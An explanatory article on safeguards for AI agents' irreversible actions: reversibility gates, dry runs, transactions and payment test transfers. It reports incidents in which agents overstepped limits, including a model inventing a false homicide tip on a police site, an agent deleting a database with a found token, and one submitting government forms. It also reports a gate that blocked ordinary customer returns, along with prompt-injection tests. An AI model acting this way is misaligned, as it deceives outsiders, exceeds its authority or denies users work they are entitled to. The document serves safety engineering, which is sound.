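A reversibility gate uses labels like these to stop risky actions before they run. To estimate how often it would do so, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from the benchmarks τ²-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests from simulated users, and AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in emails or web pages can hijack an agent. Hidden instructions appeared in 949 of the runs, and the other 1,209 involved no attack.

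In the runs without an attack, the gate would have stopped the agent 1,904 times, at more than a fifth of its tool calls. Only 119 of the 770 such runs that originally succeeded would have finished without a stop. A much cruder gate that stopped every call that writes anything would have stopped the agent 1,895 times, so the finer scale did not reduce interruptions. Saving copies of files first would have removed only one stop, because few actions qualified.

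The gate did better against attacks. In 29 runs, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. The gate would have stopped that action in all 29, compared with 18 for the cruder gate. The 11 extra cases all depend on treating a web page fetch as a call that could send information out, since the requested address can carry data. Once an agent has read data, the gate rates any such call R4 unless the company has approved the destination. A replay also can't show what an agent or its user would have done after being stopped.

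A person who has to approve 1,904 actions, most of them harmless, will probably start approving them without reading them. Alternatively, the software could refuse any action it classifies as irreversible, without asking anyone.

### POLAR and the cost of refusing

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested such a gate. For every action that would change something, POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would reverse the action. It uses a hand-written list of how each tool's effects can be reversed and a record of the current state, rebuilt from the database and the agent's calls so far.

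POLAR gives each step in the reversing sequence a score from 0 to 1. A step that restores the earlier state exactly scores w, a weight that reflects how confident the list's author is in the entry. If the exact reversal works only under some condition, the step scores w when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A step that compensates at a loss scores w × (1 − loss). Irreversible effects and effects on the outside world score 0.

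The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step. Suppose an agent wants to add a bag to one booking and cancel another. Removing the bag scores 1. Rebooking the cancelled trip incurs a fee, and with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 10% it scores 0.81. POLAR vetoes anything that scores below 0.80 or lacks a complete reversing sequence, so the pair would narrowly pass with a score of 0.81. If the agent also wanted to send something to an outside party, the score would fall to 0. On a veto, POLAR replaces the agent's message with a standard refusal.

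An engineer can see exactly which step caused POLAR's veto, which is an advantage over asking a language model for its opinion. But POLAR never runs the reversing sequence or simulates the state after the action, so a high score doesn't prove that recovery would work. If the author of the list forgets to record an outside effect, POLAR can approve an irreversible action.

Kang and colleagues ran six models on three τ²-bench domains, with up to 150 valid runs for each combination. The table shows each model's average reward (from 0 to 1) on airline tasks without a gate, and how much its average reward changed with POLAR in each domain.

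| Model | Airline reward, no gate | Airline change | Retail change | Telecom change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

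On airline tasks, POLAR raised the reward of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 and lowered it for the two strongest. It raised the reward in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and domain. The worst result was for GPT-OSS-120B in retail, where the reward fell from 0.455 to 0.213. There, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are what customers ask for.

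The search for a reversing sequence may not have caused the airline gains either. When Kang and colleagues removed most of the list's entries, the resulting version refused nearly every change. For Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, that version gained 0.087 over its own baseline, while the full version gained 0.080 in a comparable run. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the experiment gives no evidence that judging reversibility worked better than refusing nearly every change.

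Different error rates could explain why refusing would help weak agents and hurt strong ones, although Kang and colleagues did not establish the cause. Suppose each right action earns $20 and each wrong one costs $200. Over 100 actions, an agent that is wrong 5% of the time earns $1,900 from its right actions and loses $1,000 on its wrong ones, so a gate that refuses everything forgoes a net gain of $900. An agent that is wrong half the time loses a net $9,000, which the same gate would prevent. With these figures, refusing everything is better than allowing everything once more than about 9% of actions are wrong.

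A reversibility score measures only how bad a mistake would be, but a probe can provide information about how likely it is. Suppose a ten-cent lookup before each action catches 80% of wrong actions and falsely stops 2% of right ones, at a cost of $5 each. The agent that is wrong 5% of the time then earns about $1,680 per 100 actions, compared with $900 without the lookup and nothing if it refuses to act. With the lookup, acting remains better than refusing until about a third of the agent's actions are wrong.

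A low reversibility score would therefore often work better as a trigger for a probe than as a reason to refuse. For instance, before returning a customer's order, the agent could check that the order number, items and refund method match the customer's request. If they all match, it can go ahead even though it can't undo some effects of the return. If something doesn't match, it can ask the customer about that specific problem, which is more useful than a general request for confirmation.

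So far, this argument rests on the arithmetic. Kang and colleagues also built a version of POLAR that asks the user to confirm risky actions, but they withheld its results because their records conflict. Neither they nor Waghmare and Sufi tested a gate that responds to a low score with a probe. Some actions should stay off limits whatever a probe finds, because the user never authorized them or no available probe could catch the likely mistake.

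### When a probe needs its own permission

A probe is also an action, so an agent should check what it changes, who will see the result and whether anyone can undo it. Reading is usually safe, but some actions that look like reading have side effects, such as the browser search tool that writes a file, the web request that carries data in its address and the Prisma preview that emptied a live database. Trial messages and form submissions need even more care, because the people who receive them don't know they are trials.

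On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about the murder and had a tip form. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone in the area who matched the description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description.

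The tip did little damage. It was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. The police, who called the delay unacceptable, learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, a date confirmed by CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The company turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

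No larger decision depended on the tip, so it was not a probe, but it shows how a trial can have real effects. Anthropic was running a test, but the form was on a working police website. The model's instructions told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying they "did not rule out form submissions". A false tip destroys nothing, so a rule against destructive actions doesn't clearly cover it. Under Reversibility Classes, the tip would be R4 because it delivers content to outsiders.

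A gate might still have missed it, because agents that use a browser often submit forms by clicking a button, and a request to click at a point on a page doesn't show what the button does. Better instructions might not have been enough either. Fortune reports a separate case in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Developers who want an agent to practise on forms should give it copies of the pages that don't send submissions to anyone.

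A probe needs its own permission if it does anything the user hasn't already authorized. A user who has approved a $40,000 payment to a supplier has in effect approved sending one dollar of it first, because the money goes to the same account for the same purpose. But if the user has only asked the agent to compare three suppliers, the agent should ask before placing even a small trial order with each, because the orders would spend money and create contracts that nobody approved.

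An agent also needs separate permission for a probe that would contact someone the approved action would not, reveal private information, or change live data that other people rely on. It should ask before using access that it found or was given for another purpose. The PocketOS agent, for example, should have asked Crane before using the token it had found, even for a harmless lookup. An agent doesn't need separate permission to read data that its task already covers, or to try something on a private copy that it can throw away.

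Asking for approval takes time and effort, which count toward c in the break-even rule. If a person had to approve every one-dollar test payment, many of the tests would no longer be worth making. A company can avoid most of this by giving permission in advance, much as the suggested policy for R2 allows a pre-approved budget. For example, it could allow test payments of up to two dollars to any account on an approved invoice, with a daily limit, and test emails only to inboxes that it owns.

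An agent that can choose between probes should start with one that affects nobody else. Before a mailing to 20,000 customers, it can send a copy to a company inbox to check for broken links or missing names. It can only learn how customers react by writing to some of them, and the person responsible for the mailing should decide how many.

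## Dry runs, static checks and simulation

An agent that can't undo an action can often find out beforehand what the action would do. It can check the action's text, get a preview from the target system, try the action on a copy, have a model predict the outcome, or run the action and hold back its effects. A probe that executes more of the action can usually reveal more mistakes, but it takes more resources and has more chances to cause harm itself.

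Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a company asks an agent to delete every account whose owner has not signed in for two years. The agent writes this database command:

`DELETE FROM accounts WHERE created_at < '2024-12-01'`

The command uses the right date but the wrong column, so it would delete every account created more than two years ago, including those of customers who signed in this morning.

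### Checking the text of an action

A static check inspects the text of a proposed action and the environment it would run in, without running anything. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested one on shell commands, the typed instructions coding agents use to run programs. The checker tests whether the shell can parse the command, whether the program is installed, and whether the program accepts the given options.

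Althoubi took 1,986 valid commands from a public collection and made 7,944 invalid ones by inventing program names, breaking the syntax or adding options that don't exist. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, typically taking about 2.5 milliseconds. The syntax and program checks caught half of the invalid commands. All the false alarms came from the option check, which collects each program's options from its help text and misses some. A version that ignored one ambiguous kind of option caught just as many errors and wrongly flagged 7.0% of the valid commands, but none of the planted errors involved that kind of option, so the benchmark couldn't measure how many such errors this version would miss.

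Four-fifths of the benchmark's commands are invalid, far more than a competent agent would produce. If an agent gets 2% of its commands wrong, 1,000 commands would produce about 19 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Given these numbers, Althoubi seems right to suggest blocking a command only for bad syntax or a missing program, and just warning the agent about a suspicious option.

Many of the errors would have done little damage anyway. If an agent misspells a program's name, the shell reports an error and the agent can try again. Althoubi calls this a clean failure. In a silent failure, the action takes effect on the wrong target without an error, so the agent carries on as if it had succeeded.

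Silent failures were common in Althoubi's second experiment, on code edits. A file may change after an agent reads it but before the agent's edit is applied. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, expressed each edit in several formats, and shifted lines or changed the indentation in the files before applying the edits.

| How the edit identifies its place | Applied correctly after the file changed | Applied wrongly with no error |
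|---|---|---|
| Quotes the old code exactly | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotes the old code, ignoring spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quotes the old code, accepting a near match | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Gives line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Inserting a single line near the top of a file made line-numbered edits overwrite the wrong code. Edits that named a function hit a different function of the same name 12.7% of the time, even in files that had not changed. A method that accepts near matches applied 98% of single edits to changed files, but its rate of silent failures rose to 39% when one edit changed two places. A stricter method, which refuses any match that isn't both close and clearly better than the next best, had one silent failure in 8,320 trials but applied only 51% of single edits to changed files.

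An edit that quotes the old code states what the agent expects to find, so if the agent is wrong, the edit fails without changing anything. Other tools could also require agents to state what they expect. The PocketOS agent identified the volume only by its ID, so Railway's software couldn't check whether it was the volume the agent meant. If the API had also required the name of the volume's environment and the agent had written "staging", the request would have failed and the database would have survived.

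A static check doesn't help with the account deletion. The command is valid SQL, and both the table and the column exist.

### Previews from the target system

A preview from the target system reflects that system's current state. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes the preview command in Terraform, a program that creates and changes cloud resources to match a written configuration. Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of machines, has two dry-run modes. Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* documents an equivalent preview for Azure, the company's cloud.

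| Preview | What it computes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| `terraform plan` | Reads the existing resources, compares them with the configuration and lists the changes needed | Errors that appear only when the cloud provider makes the changes |
| Kubernetes client dry run | Prints the request it would send | Every check on the server |
| Kubernetes server dry run | Checks permissions, fills in defaults, merges the change with the existing object and validates the result | Storing the object and everything that happens afterwards |
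| Azure what-if | Predicts how each resource would change | Linked templates, values known only at deployment, and anything beyond its size limits |

Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* (2019) explains that a client-side dry run never contacts the server, so it misses any rule that only the server enforces. A server-side dry run goes through every stage of a real request except storage. An agent should normally use the server-side dry run and then `kubectl diff`, which shows only the differences between the current object and the previewed one.

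A server dry run stops before the change takes effect. According to Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, no programs start and the cluster contacts no external systems. A request to run a program with a misspelled name can therefore pass. A dry run can also reject a correct change. If an agent previews a new namespace (a kind of folder) together with an object inside it, Kubernetes rejects the object because the dry run never created the namespace.

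Kubernetes also guards against previews with side effects, the problem that destroyed the Prisma user's database. Companies can add their own checks to the server, and some of these change things as they run. For example, *KEP-576*, the design proposal for the dry-run feature, mentions quota checks that update the remaining quota with each request. If a dry run would trigger a check with side effects, Kubernetes rejects the dry run. This depends on companies correctly labeling which of their checks have side effects.

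Azure's preview makes both kinds of error. It can list a property as deleted when the deployment will set it to its default, and it reports a change whenever a property depends on a certain function it can't evaluate. These false alarms waste time and may lead an agent to disregard warnings.

The false passes are worse. After expanding 500 nested templates, or after five minutes, the preview labels all remaining resources "Ignore". It uses the same label for resources that the deployment will leave alone, so an agent could easily mistake unexamined resources for unaffected ones. Resources deployed through template links don't appear. Sometimes the preview also has to skip a whole module, and Microsoft notes that older versions of its command-line tools did this without a warning. The software around the agent should treat anything the preview skipped as unchecked.

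A preview usually requires the same permissions as the real change. Kubernetes requires this for every dry run, and Azure normally does too. A company therefore can't make an agent safe by giving it credentials that only allow previews. It can instead keep the credentials in the software surrounding the agent, which runs the preview and makes the change only if the result is acceptable. Terraform can output its plan as structured data, so this software could, for instance, block every plan that deletes a database, even if the agent doesn't notice the deletion.

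### Counting and sampling before a deletion

For the account deletion, the agent can write its own preview by keeping the condition and replacing the deletion with a count:

`SELECT count(*) FROM accounts WHERE created_at < '2024-12-01'`

The database returns a count of 31,200 out of 48,000 accounts. That number means little by itself, but the agent also finds in a company report that 40,000 customers signed in during the past year. At most 8,000 accounts can be inactive, so the command must be wrong.

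To find out why, the agent looks at 20 randomly chosen rows that match the condition. Seventeen are for accounts whose users have signed in within the last two years. All 20 have old creation dates, so the agent sees that it filtered on the wrong column. It replaces `created_at` with `last_login` and counts again. This time 4,100 accounts match, which is consistent with the report.

The agent should then sample the new matches, including the ones with the most recent sign-ins, because a mistake in the cutoff date would show up there first. It should also count the accounts with no recorded sign-in, which the command would skip because SQL doesn't treat a missing date as earlier than the cutoff. That error is much less serious, since the company can still delete those accounts later.

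All of this takes a few seconds and changes nothing. It worked because the original mistake affected most of the matching rows. A sample of 20 would probably miss a mistake that affected only one row in a hundred.

### Copies and simulated outcomes

Counting rows doesn't show what else will happen when they are deleted. The agent could restore last night's backup to a separate server, run the deletion there and check whether the company's website still works. This would also test the backup.

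Tests on a copy are less informative the more the copy differs from the original. It may have different settings, less data or no connection to the payment system. The copy also has to be isolated from the live system, as the PocketOS and Prisma cases show, so an agent working on it should have credentials that are valid only there.

Agents can't copy some systems, including most websites that belong to other companies. WebDreamer, a 2024 system for web agents, used a language model to describe what each possible click would do and then choose the best predicted outcome. Such a simulation never touches the website, so it can't harm it, but it also produces no new evidence about it. A general-purpose model might predict that clicking "Place order" usually spends money, which could prevent some careless clicks. But if the agent is wrong about a particular fact, the simulation will probably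 contain the same error. A model that predicted the effect of the PocketOS deletion from the agent's own notes would have predicted the loss of a staging volume.

Simulation can add information if the simulator is built from records of the real system, such as logs of what happened after earlier changes. Without such records, a simulation is more like extra reasoning than a probe, and an agent shouldn't use it as the only check before an irreversible action.

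### Running the action and holding back its effects

Databases have long offered a more reliable method, the transaction. A transaction is a group of commands whose changes become permanent, and normally visible to other users, only when the program commits them. Until then, the program can discard the changes by rolling the transaction back.

In the example, the agent starts a transaction, counts the customers' orders, runs the corrected deletion and counts the orders again. The database reports 4,100 deleted accounts, as expected, but 12,300 orders have disappeared too, because the database is configured to delete a customer's orders along with the account. The agent rolls back the transaction and asks whether the company needs to keep the orders. Counting the matching accounts could not have revealed the lost orders, because a count doesn't run the deletion.

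A trial deletion that is rolled back can still have side effects, and it can miss errors. If the deletion makes the database call an outside service, the rollback can't retract the call. Some databases can postpone certain checks until commit, so a deletion that works inside the transaction may still fail when it is committed. In MySQL, commands that change a table's structure commit immediately, so a later rollback does nothing. The transaction also locks the rows it has changed, and because a language model can take a minute to decide on its next step, other users might be unable to sign in or place orders during that time. It is better for the agent to write a script that runs the deletion, records the counts and rolls back straight away.

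*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from databases to everything an agent does during a task. It intercepts each tool call. It makes file changes in a shadow copy, which the agent sees when it rereads the files, and holds messages and other outgoing actions in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce each later one. At the end, Cordon checks all the pending changes together and either commits or discards them.

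Checking an agent's steps together can reveal problems that no single step shows. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reads application logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to colleagues. Reading logs and sending messages are routine, but this message is derived from a secret. In another example, a cleanup command stays inside the folder where the agent may work, so an ordinary sandbox allows it. Cordon collects the deletions before applying them, finds more than its policy allows, and discards the deletions.

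Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows, and without protection the agent caused the harmful effect in all of them. Stand-ins for existing defences prevented it in 14 and detected it too late in another five, while Cordon prevented it in all 45. The result is promising, but the comparison favours Cordon because the researchers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk it checks for and tested nine types of existing defence on five workflows each. A company that used several of those defences together might have stopped more than 14.

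Cordon didn't noticeably interfere with ordinary work. On a subset of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the agent's success rate was 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it was 100% with and without Cordon. When someone approved every pending action in the risky workflows, the average task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6, including the wait for approval. Rolling back took about four milliseconds, and the agent could then resume its task in all 15 trials. After restoring files with Git's usual command, a median of 73 differences remained, and the agent could not resume its task in any trial.

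These guarantees cover only tools that Cordon can observe and control. While actions are staged, the agent also can't learn how the outside world responds to them, such as whether an email bounces or a supplier has run out of stock.

### Saving the old state before a real change

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoAgent* that much of the work agents do can't be staged. An engineer repairing a Kubernetes cluster, for example, has to apply a change and see how the cluster reacts before choosing the next step. CoAgent therefore lets changes take effect immediately but prepares to undo them.

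In CoAgent, each tool that changes something has three parts. The "prepare" part saves whatever an undo would need, "exec" makes the change, and "reverse" restores the earlier state. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool saves its structure and all its rows, because nobody can reconstruct them afterward. If a tool's action can't be reversed, such as sending an email or making a payment, CoAgent holds the call until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished.

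CoAgent is mainly designed to let several agents work on one system at the same time, so it also addresses the risk that an undo will erase another agent's later work. To undo an early change, it first undoes the later changes that depend on it, in reverse order, and then notifies the agents that made them. On ten tasks designed to cause conflicts, its success rate was within 5% of running the agents one at a time, and it was 1.4 times as fast. Agents without coordination succeeded in only 13% of trials.

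In a separate test on 71 cluster-maintenance tasks, CoAgent completed 63, while an agent using ordinary shell commands completed 45. CoAgent also took 20% less time and cost 14% less. Lyu and colleagues found a working reverse operation for all 12 tools that changed something. But they attribute the higher success rate mainly to the growing collection of tools, which gave the agent ideas about what to look for. The experiment doesn't show that saving the old state prevented any failures.

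If the undo works, the action can serve as its own probe, because the agent can make the change, inspect the real result and reverse the change if necessary. The agent has to inspect the result before it finishes its task, because CoAgent deletes the saved state when the task ends.

### Changes between the preview and the action

A preview describes the system at one moment, and the action runs later. HashiCorp warns that if the system changes in the meantime, a configuration can have a different effect from the one shown in an earlier plan. This is more likely if an agent waits an hour for somebody to approve the preview.

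One remedy is for the agent to run exactly what it previewed. Terraform can save a plan to a file, and HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* explains that applying the file performs those exact changes, even if the configuration or the infrastructure has changed since. Without a saved file, Terraform calculates a new plan, which could include changes nobody has reviewed. A saved plan may contain passwords in plain text, so the agent has to store it securely.

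However, running the same steps doesn't guarantee the same result. If a colleague has moved a live service onto a server that the plan deletes, the saved plan will still delete that server. The software also has to detect outdated previews. According to HashiCorp, HCP Terraform, the hosted version, discards a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed before someone confirms the plan. This check misses changes made outside Terraform that aren't yet in the record.

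Kubernetes gives every object a version that changes with each update. An agent can read the object, preview its change and then send the real request with the version it read. If the object has changed since, Kubernetes rejects the request with a conflict error, so the agent doesn't unknowingly apply a change it previewed on an outdated object. Requiring an agent to quote the old code when it edits a file has the same effect, because the edit fails if that code has changed.

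For the account deletion, the agent can save the list of 4,100 accounts it checked and delete only accounts on that list that still meet the condition. If a customer signs in while the agent waits for approval, their account stays, whereas it would be deleted if the agent used only the list. The agent also needs the list because other accounts could meet the condition by then, and nobody would have checked them.

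Approvals can become outdated too. In *CAVA*, Wang (2026) proposes converting each action to a standard form and attaching the approval to a fingerprint of that form. If the agent changes the target or starts a new session, it needs a new approval. This prevents an agent from getting approval for one action and running another, but the fingerprint doesn't cover the data the action will affect. The accounts that match the approved deletion could change while its fingerprint stays the same, so the agent still needs the saved list.

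### Effects the preview leaves out

Deleting an account may cause a nightly job to email the customer that their account is closed, or to send a delivery company a request to cancel a parcel. Neither effect appears in the count or the rolled-back transaction, because both happen after the commit and in other systems.

No remedy is complete, but the agent can begin by reading the database's triggers and looking for scheduled jobs and connected services that use the accounts table. It can then run the deletion on a copy whose outgoing messages go to inboxes the company owns, and wait for the nightly job to run. Cordon would hold an email that the agent sent through one of its tools, but not one that another company's software sent in response to a committed change. If important effects remain unknown, the agent can learn about them only from a live trial on a few accounts.

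### A successful preview of the wrong action

A preview shows what an action would do, but an unintended action can run without errors. Althoubi states that static checks can't detect a valid command with a harmful effect. A blockchain payment to the wrong address also succeeds in simulation. For mistakes like these, the false-pass rate m is close to 100% unless someone compares the preview with what the user wanted.

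The agent needs to compare the preview with information from a source other than the command itself. In the example, 31,200 looked wrong only because the agent had an independent number from the company's report. An agent that reads the result first can easily rationalize it, so it should write down what it expects before it runs the preview, such as "fewer than 8,000 accounts, none with a sign-in since December 2024". The surrounding software can then compare the two and stop the action if they differ.

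An agent can't always learn from the database what the user intended. Suppose 380 of the 4,100 accounts belong to customers who pay a monthly subscription but never sign in. The user asked the agent to delete the accounts of everyone who hasn't signed in for two years, but probably wasn't thinking of paying customers. The agent should ask about those 380 accounts before deleting them.

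## Test payments, holds and account checks

Payments are hard to preview because the payer's software can't see who controls the recipient's account. An agent can confirm beforehand that it has enough money and that the account number has the right format. To learn more, it has to ask the recipient's bank or make a real transaction. Payment rails, the systems that move money, differ in which checks they offer and in how easily a payer can recover a mistaken payment.

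### Checking a bank account

American companies pay many of their staff and suppliers through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), a network that passes payments between banks. Before paying a new account, a company can send it a prenotification, or prenote, a zero-dollar ACH entry. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, explains in *Account Information Improvements Through the ACH Network* (2020) that the receiving bank replies only if the account details are wrong. According to EPCOR's *ACH Quick Reference Guide for Corporate Users* (2019), since updated for the 2026 rules, the company can send its first real payment on the third banking day after the prenote settles if it hasn't received a return or a correction.

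The sender of a prenote counts no reply as a pass. In 2020 Nacha proposed that banks answer every prenote with a yes or no within about a day, because many companies found the existing process slow and inconclusive. EPCOR's guide still describes the old procedure.

The American Bankers Association's *Request for Comment on Account Information Improvements Through the ACH Network* notes that a prenote confirms the account number but not the account's name or owner. It adds that some banks still value prenotes, which can cost less than a private validation service.

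For a single large payment, however, a prenote mostly catches mistakes that would have done little damage. If an account doesn't exist, the receiving bank has to return the real payment too, normally within two banking days. Suppose one in 500 payouts of $50,000 has a wrong account number, and that 80% of the wrong numbers match no open account while the rest belong to strangers. If a returned payment costs $20 in staff time, the prenote saves about three cents per payout. It doesn't prevent the payments to strangers, which cost $20 per payout when averaged over all payouts. The false-pass rate m is therefore 20% when measured by the number of errors and nearly 100% when measured by the money lost.

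A micro-deposit, which Nacha calls a micro-entry, requires an answer from the recipient. A company sends one or more credits of less than a dollar, say 17 cents and 42 cents, labelled "ACCTVERIFY". The recipient finds the amounts on a bank statement and reports them to the company. The company may take the money back with matching debits, as long as the recipient loses nothing overall. Nacha's *Micro-Entries (Phase 1)* forbids any further payment until this process is complete, and states that a company can't treat silence as confirmation. The company also needs the recipient's authorization to send the micro-entries.

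The Atlanta Fed's *As with Nuclear Disarmament, So with ACH* (2016) reported that micro-entries took five to seven business days, though same-day ACH could speed them up. It also cited a large online company where about 30% of customers who chose this method never confirmed the amounts. An agent would have to treat those cases as unresolved, so the false-alarm rate f could be high even if nearly all account numbers were right.

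Someone who correctly reports the two test amounts can probably see the account's transactions, but may not be the person the company means to pay. Jeffcoat (2023), in *Account Validation Does Not Guarantee Ownership or Authorization*, warns companies against confusing access with identity, and Nacha's *Account Validation FAQs* (2020) separate checking that an account is open from checking who owns it. A fraudster who emails an agent new bank details for a supplier can read the two amounts and report them correctly. Micro-entries are much better at catching typing errors and people who claim somebody else's account.

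A payee-name check partly fixes this weakness. The payer's bank sends the name and account number to the recipient's bank, which reports within seconds whether they match, nearly match or don't match. British banks call this Confirmation of Payee, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a free equivalent since October 2025. The check would catch a fraudster whose account is in another name, but not one who has opened an account under a company name close to the supplier's. It can also raise a false alarm when a business trades under a different name from the one on its account. A match also doesn't show that the agent owes the business money.

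### Card holds and zero-value checks

A card payment normally has two stages. The merchant asks the bank that issued the card to authorize an amount, and the bank either refuses or puts a hold on that amount. The merchant can then capture the money, which makes the payment, or release the hold. An unused hold expires, often after about a week. RapidCents' *Agentic Payments Explained* stresses that the issuing bank decides whether to approve a payment, so an agent can't authorize its own payments.

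A hold tests the full amount without moving it, which a small test payment can't do. Suppose a travel company's agent wants to book a $900 room for a customer. It can put a hold on the customer's card, check that the hotel still has the room, and capture the $900 only once the hotel confirms. If the room is gone, the agent releases the hold, and the customer has only lost the use of $900 of credit for a while.

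The hold is much less useful to an agent that is buying something. The merchant requests it, and an approval shows that the buyer's card works but gives no evidence that the merchant will deliver.

A merchant can use a zero-value check to ask the issuer whether a card is valid without reserving any money. The check takes seconds, and a merchant might run it before saving a card for a subscription. A pass doesn't show that the card will have enough credit when the first bill is due.

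| Check | What a pass shows | What remains unknown | Time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prenote | The bank has not reported a problem with the account number | Who owns the account | Until the third banking day after settlement | A small processing fee and the delay |
| Micro-entry | Someone with access to the account reported the amounts | Whether that person is the intended recipient | Up to about a week | Less than $1 per credit, plus the recipient's effort |
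| Payee-name check | The name matches the account | Whether the payer owes that party money | Seconds | Often free to the payer |
| Card hold | The issuer has approved and reserved the full amount | Whether the merchant will deliver | Seconds, then up to several days before capture | A small fee and the customer's tied-up credit |
| Zero-value card check | The card is valid | Whether it can cover a later payment | Seconds | A small fee |
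| Small blockchain transfer, confirmed by the recipient | The recipient received the token at that address on that network | Whether the full payment will go to the same place | Minutes, plus the wait for a reply | A network fee and the recipient's time |

### Getting a mistaken payment back

When a payment is easier to recover, the loss L in the break-even rule is smaller and the case for a test is weaker. In the earlier payout example, a test broke even at $944 when the company could never recover a wrong payment. If the company expected to recover 80% of the money, the test would break even at about $4,700, ignoring the cost of recovery.

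| Rail | What a payer can do about a mistake |
|---|---|
| Card | Dispute the charge, which can take months and may fail |
| ACH payment to a supplier | Send a reversal within five banking days for certain errors, or ask for a return |
| Wire transfer | Ask for a recall, which is difficult in practice |
| Instant bank payment | Ask for a return, with no right to one |
| Blockchain transfer | Ask the recipient, or in some cases ask the token's issuer to freeze the money |

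An agent paying a supplier by ACH sends a credit, which has weaker protection than a consumer debit. A consumer can dispute an unauthorized debit for 60 days. According to EPCOR's guide, a company can't recall a payment once the network's operator has received it. The company can send a second entry to reverse the first, but Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement* allows this only for listed errors, such as a duplicate, a wrong recipient or a wrong amount. According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the receiving bank doesn't have to process the reversal and can return it if the account no longer holds enough money.

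The company's bank can also ask the receiving bank to return a payment for any reason. According to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* (2024), the receiving bank must reply within ten banking days but may refuse. These procedures work best when the money has gone to an honest stranger who hasn't noticed it. An agent should ask the supplier to confirm a large ACH payment on the day it arrives, while there is still time for a reversal, although a fraudster may already have emptied the account.

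Instant payments leave less time to notice a mistake. Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers* reports that the Federal Reserve describes them as irrevocable, and that American consumers can't get a refund if a scammer tricks them into authorizing one. The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2024) include a message for requesting a return, but the recipient doesn't have to give the money back.

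Using an agent can also weaken a payer's legal position. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) argues that a user who gives payment credentials to an agent is generally responsible to the bank for what the agent does with them, unless the bank knew the user had withdrawn permission or the bank failed to follow its own security procedures. A company may therefore not be able to get a refund by calling an agent's mistake an unauthorized payment.

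### The right address on the wrong network

Tests are most worthwhile for blockchain transfers, because the payer usually can't recover anything and a test is cheap. Whale Alert (2026) recorded a transfer of about $180 million in November 2026 with a network fee of 0.000008 ether, worth a few cents at most. Getting an answer from the recipient costs more. If that takes $5 of staff time and the other figures in the payout example stay the same, a test breaks even at about $2,900.

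*Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, from the payments newsletter fintechpov, describes a mistake that ordinary checks miss. An agent pays suppliers in USDC, a stablecoin designed to stay worth one dollar. USDC exists on several blockchains, including Ethereum and Base. The agent takes a supplier's address from its records, chooses Base and sends the money. But the supplier's wallet is a program that runs only on Ethereum. The same address is valid on Base, but the supplier doesn't control it there and can't spend money sent to it.

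The payment passes every check the company has set up: the amount is within the limit, the address is on the approved list, and the agent has permission to send payouts. The transfer also succeeds in simulation. But the company's records identify the destination only by its address, when they also need to specify the network and the exact token. A supplier that accepts ordinary USDC may be unable to use USDC.e, a version bridged from another blockchain. A payment sent on the wrong network is usually easier to recover if it went to a personal wallet, because one key often controls the same address on several networks.

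Suppose the agent sends one dollar first. The transfer appears on Base within seconds and the software reports success. If the agent counts this as a pass, the test will miss every mistake of this kind, because the full payment would succeed in the same way. The agent needs the supplier to confirm that the dollar arrived, and it should ask through a channel it already trusts, such as a phone number from the original contract. A reply to the email that contained the address might go to a fraudster.

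It is better for the agent to ask the supplier to send the dollar back than to ask whether it arrived. Anyone can look up an address on a public website and see a dollar there, so a supplier might say yes without having access to it. Sending it back shows that they can use money on that network. The agent should also check for a minimum deposit, because some exchanges don't credit smaller transfers, and a one-dollar test might then fail even though the destination is right.

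fintechpov proposes building this habit into the software that authorizes payments, under the name "progressive commitment". The agent takes a small or reversible step, uses the result to update its confidence, and commits more only when its confidence passes a set threshold. If the supplier never confirms the test, the agent doesn't pay. This is a practitioner's design, and fintechpov had not yet built a prototype, so there are no results to show how well it works.

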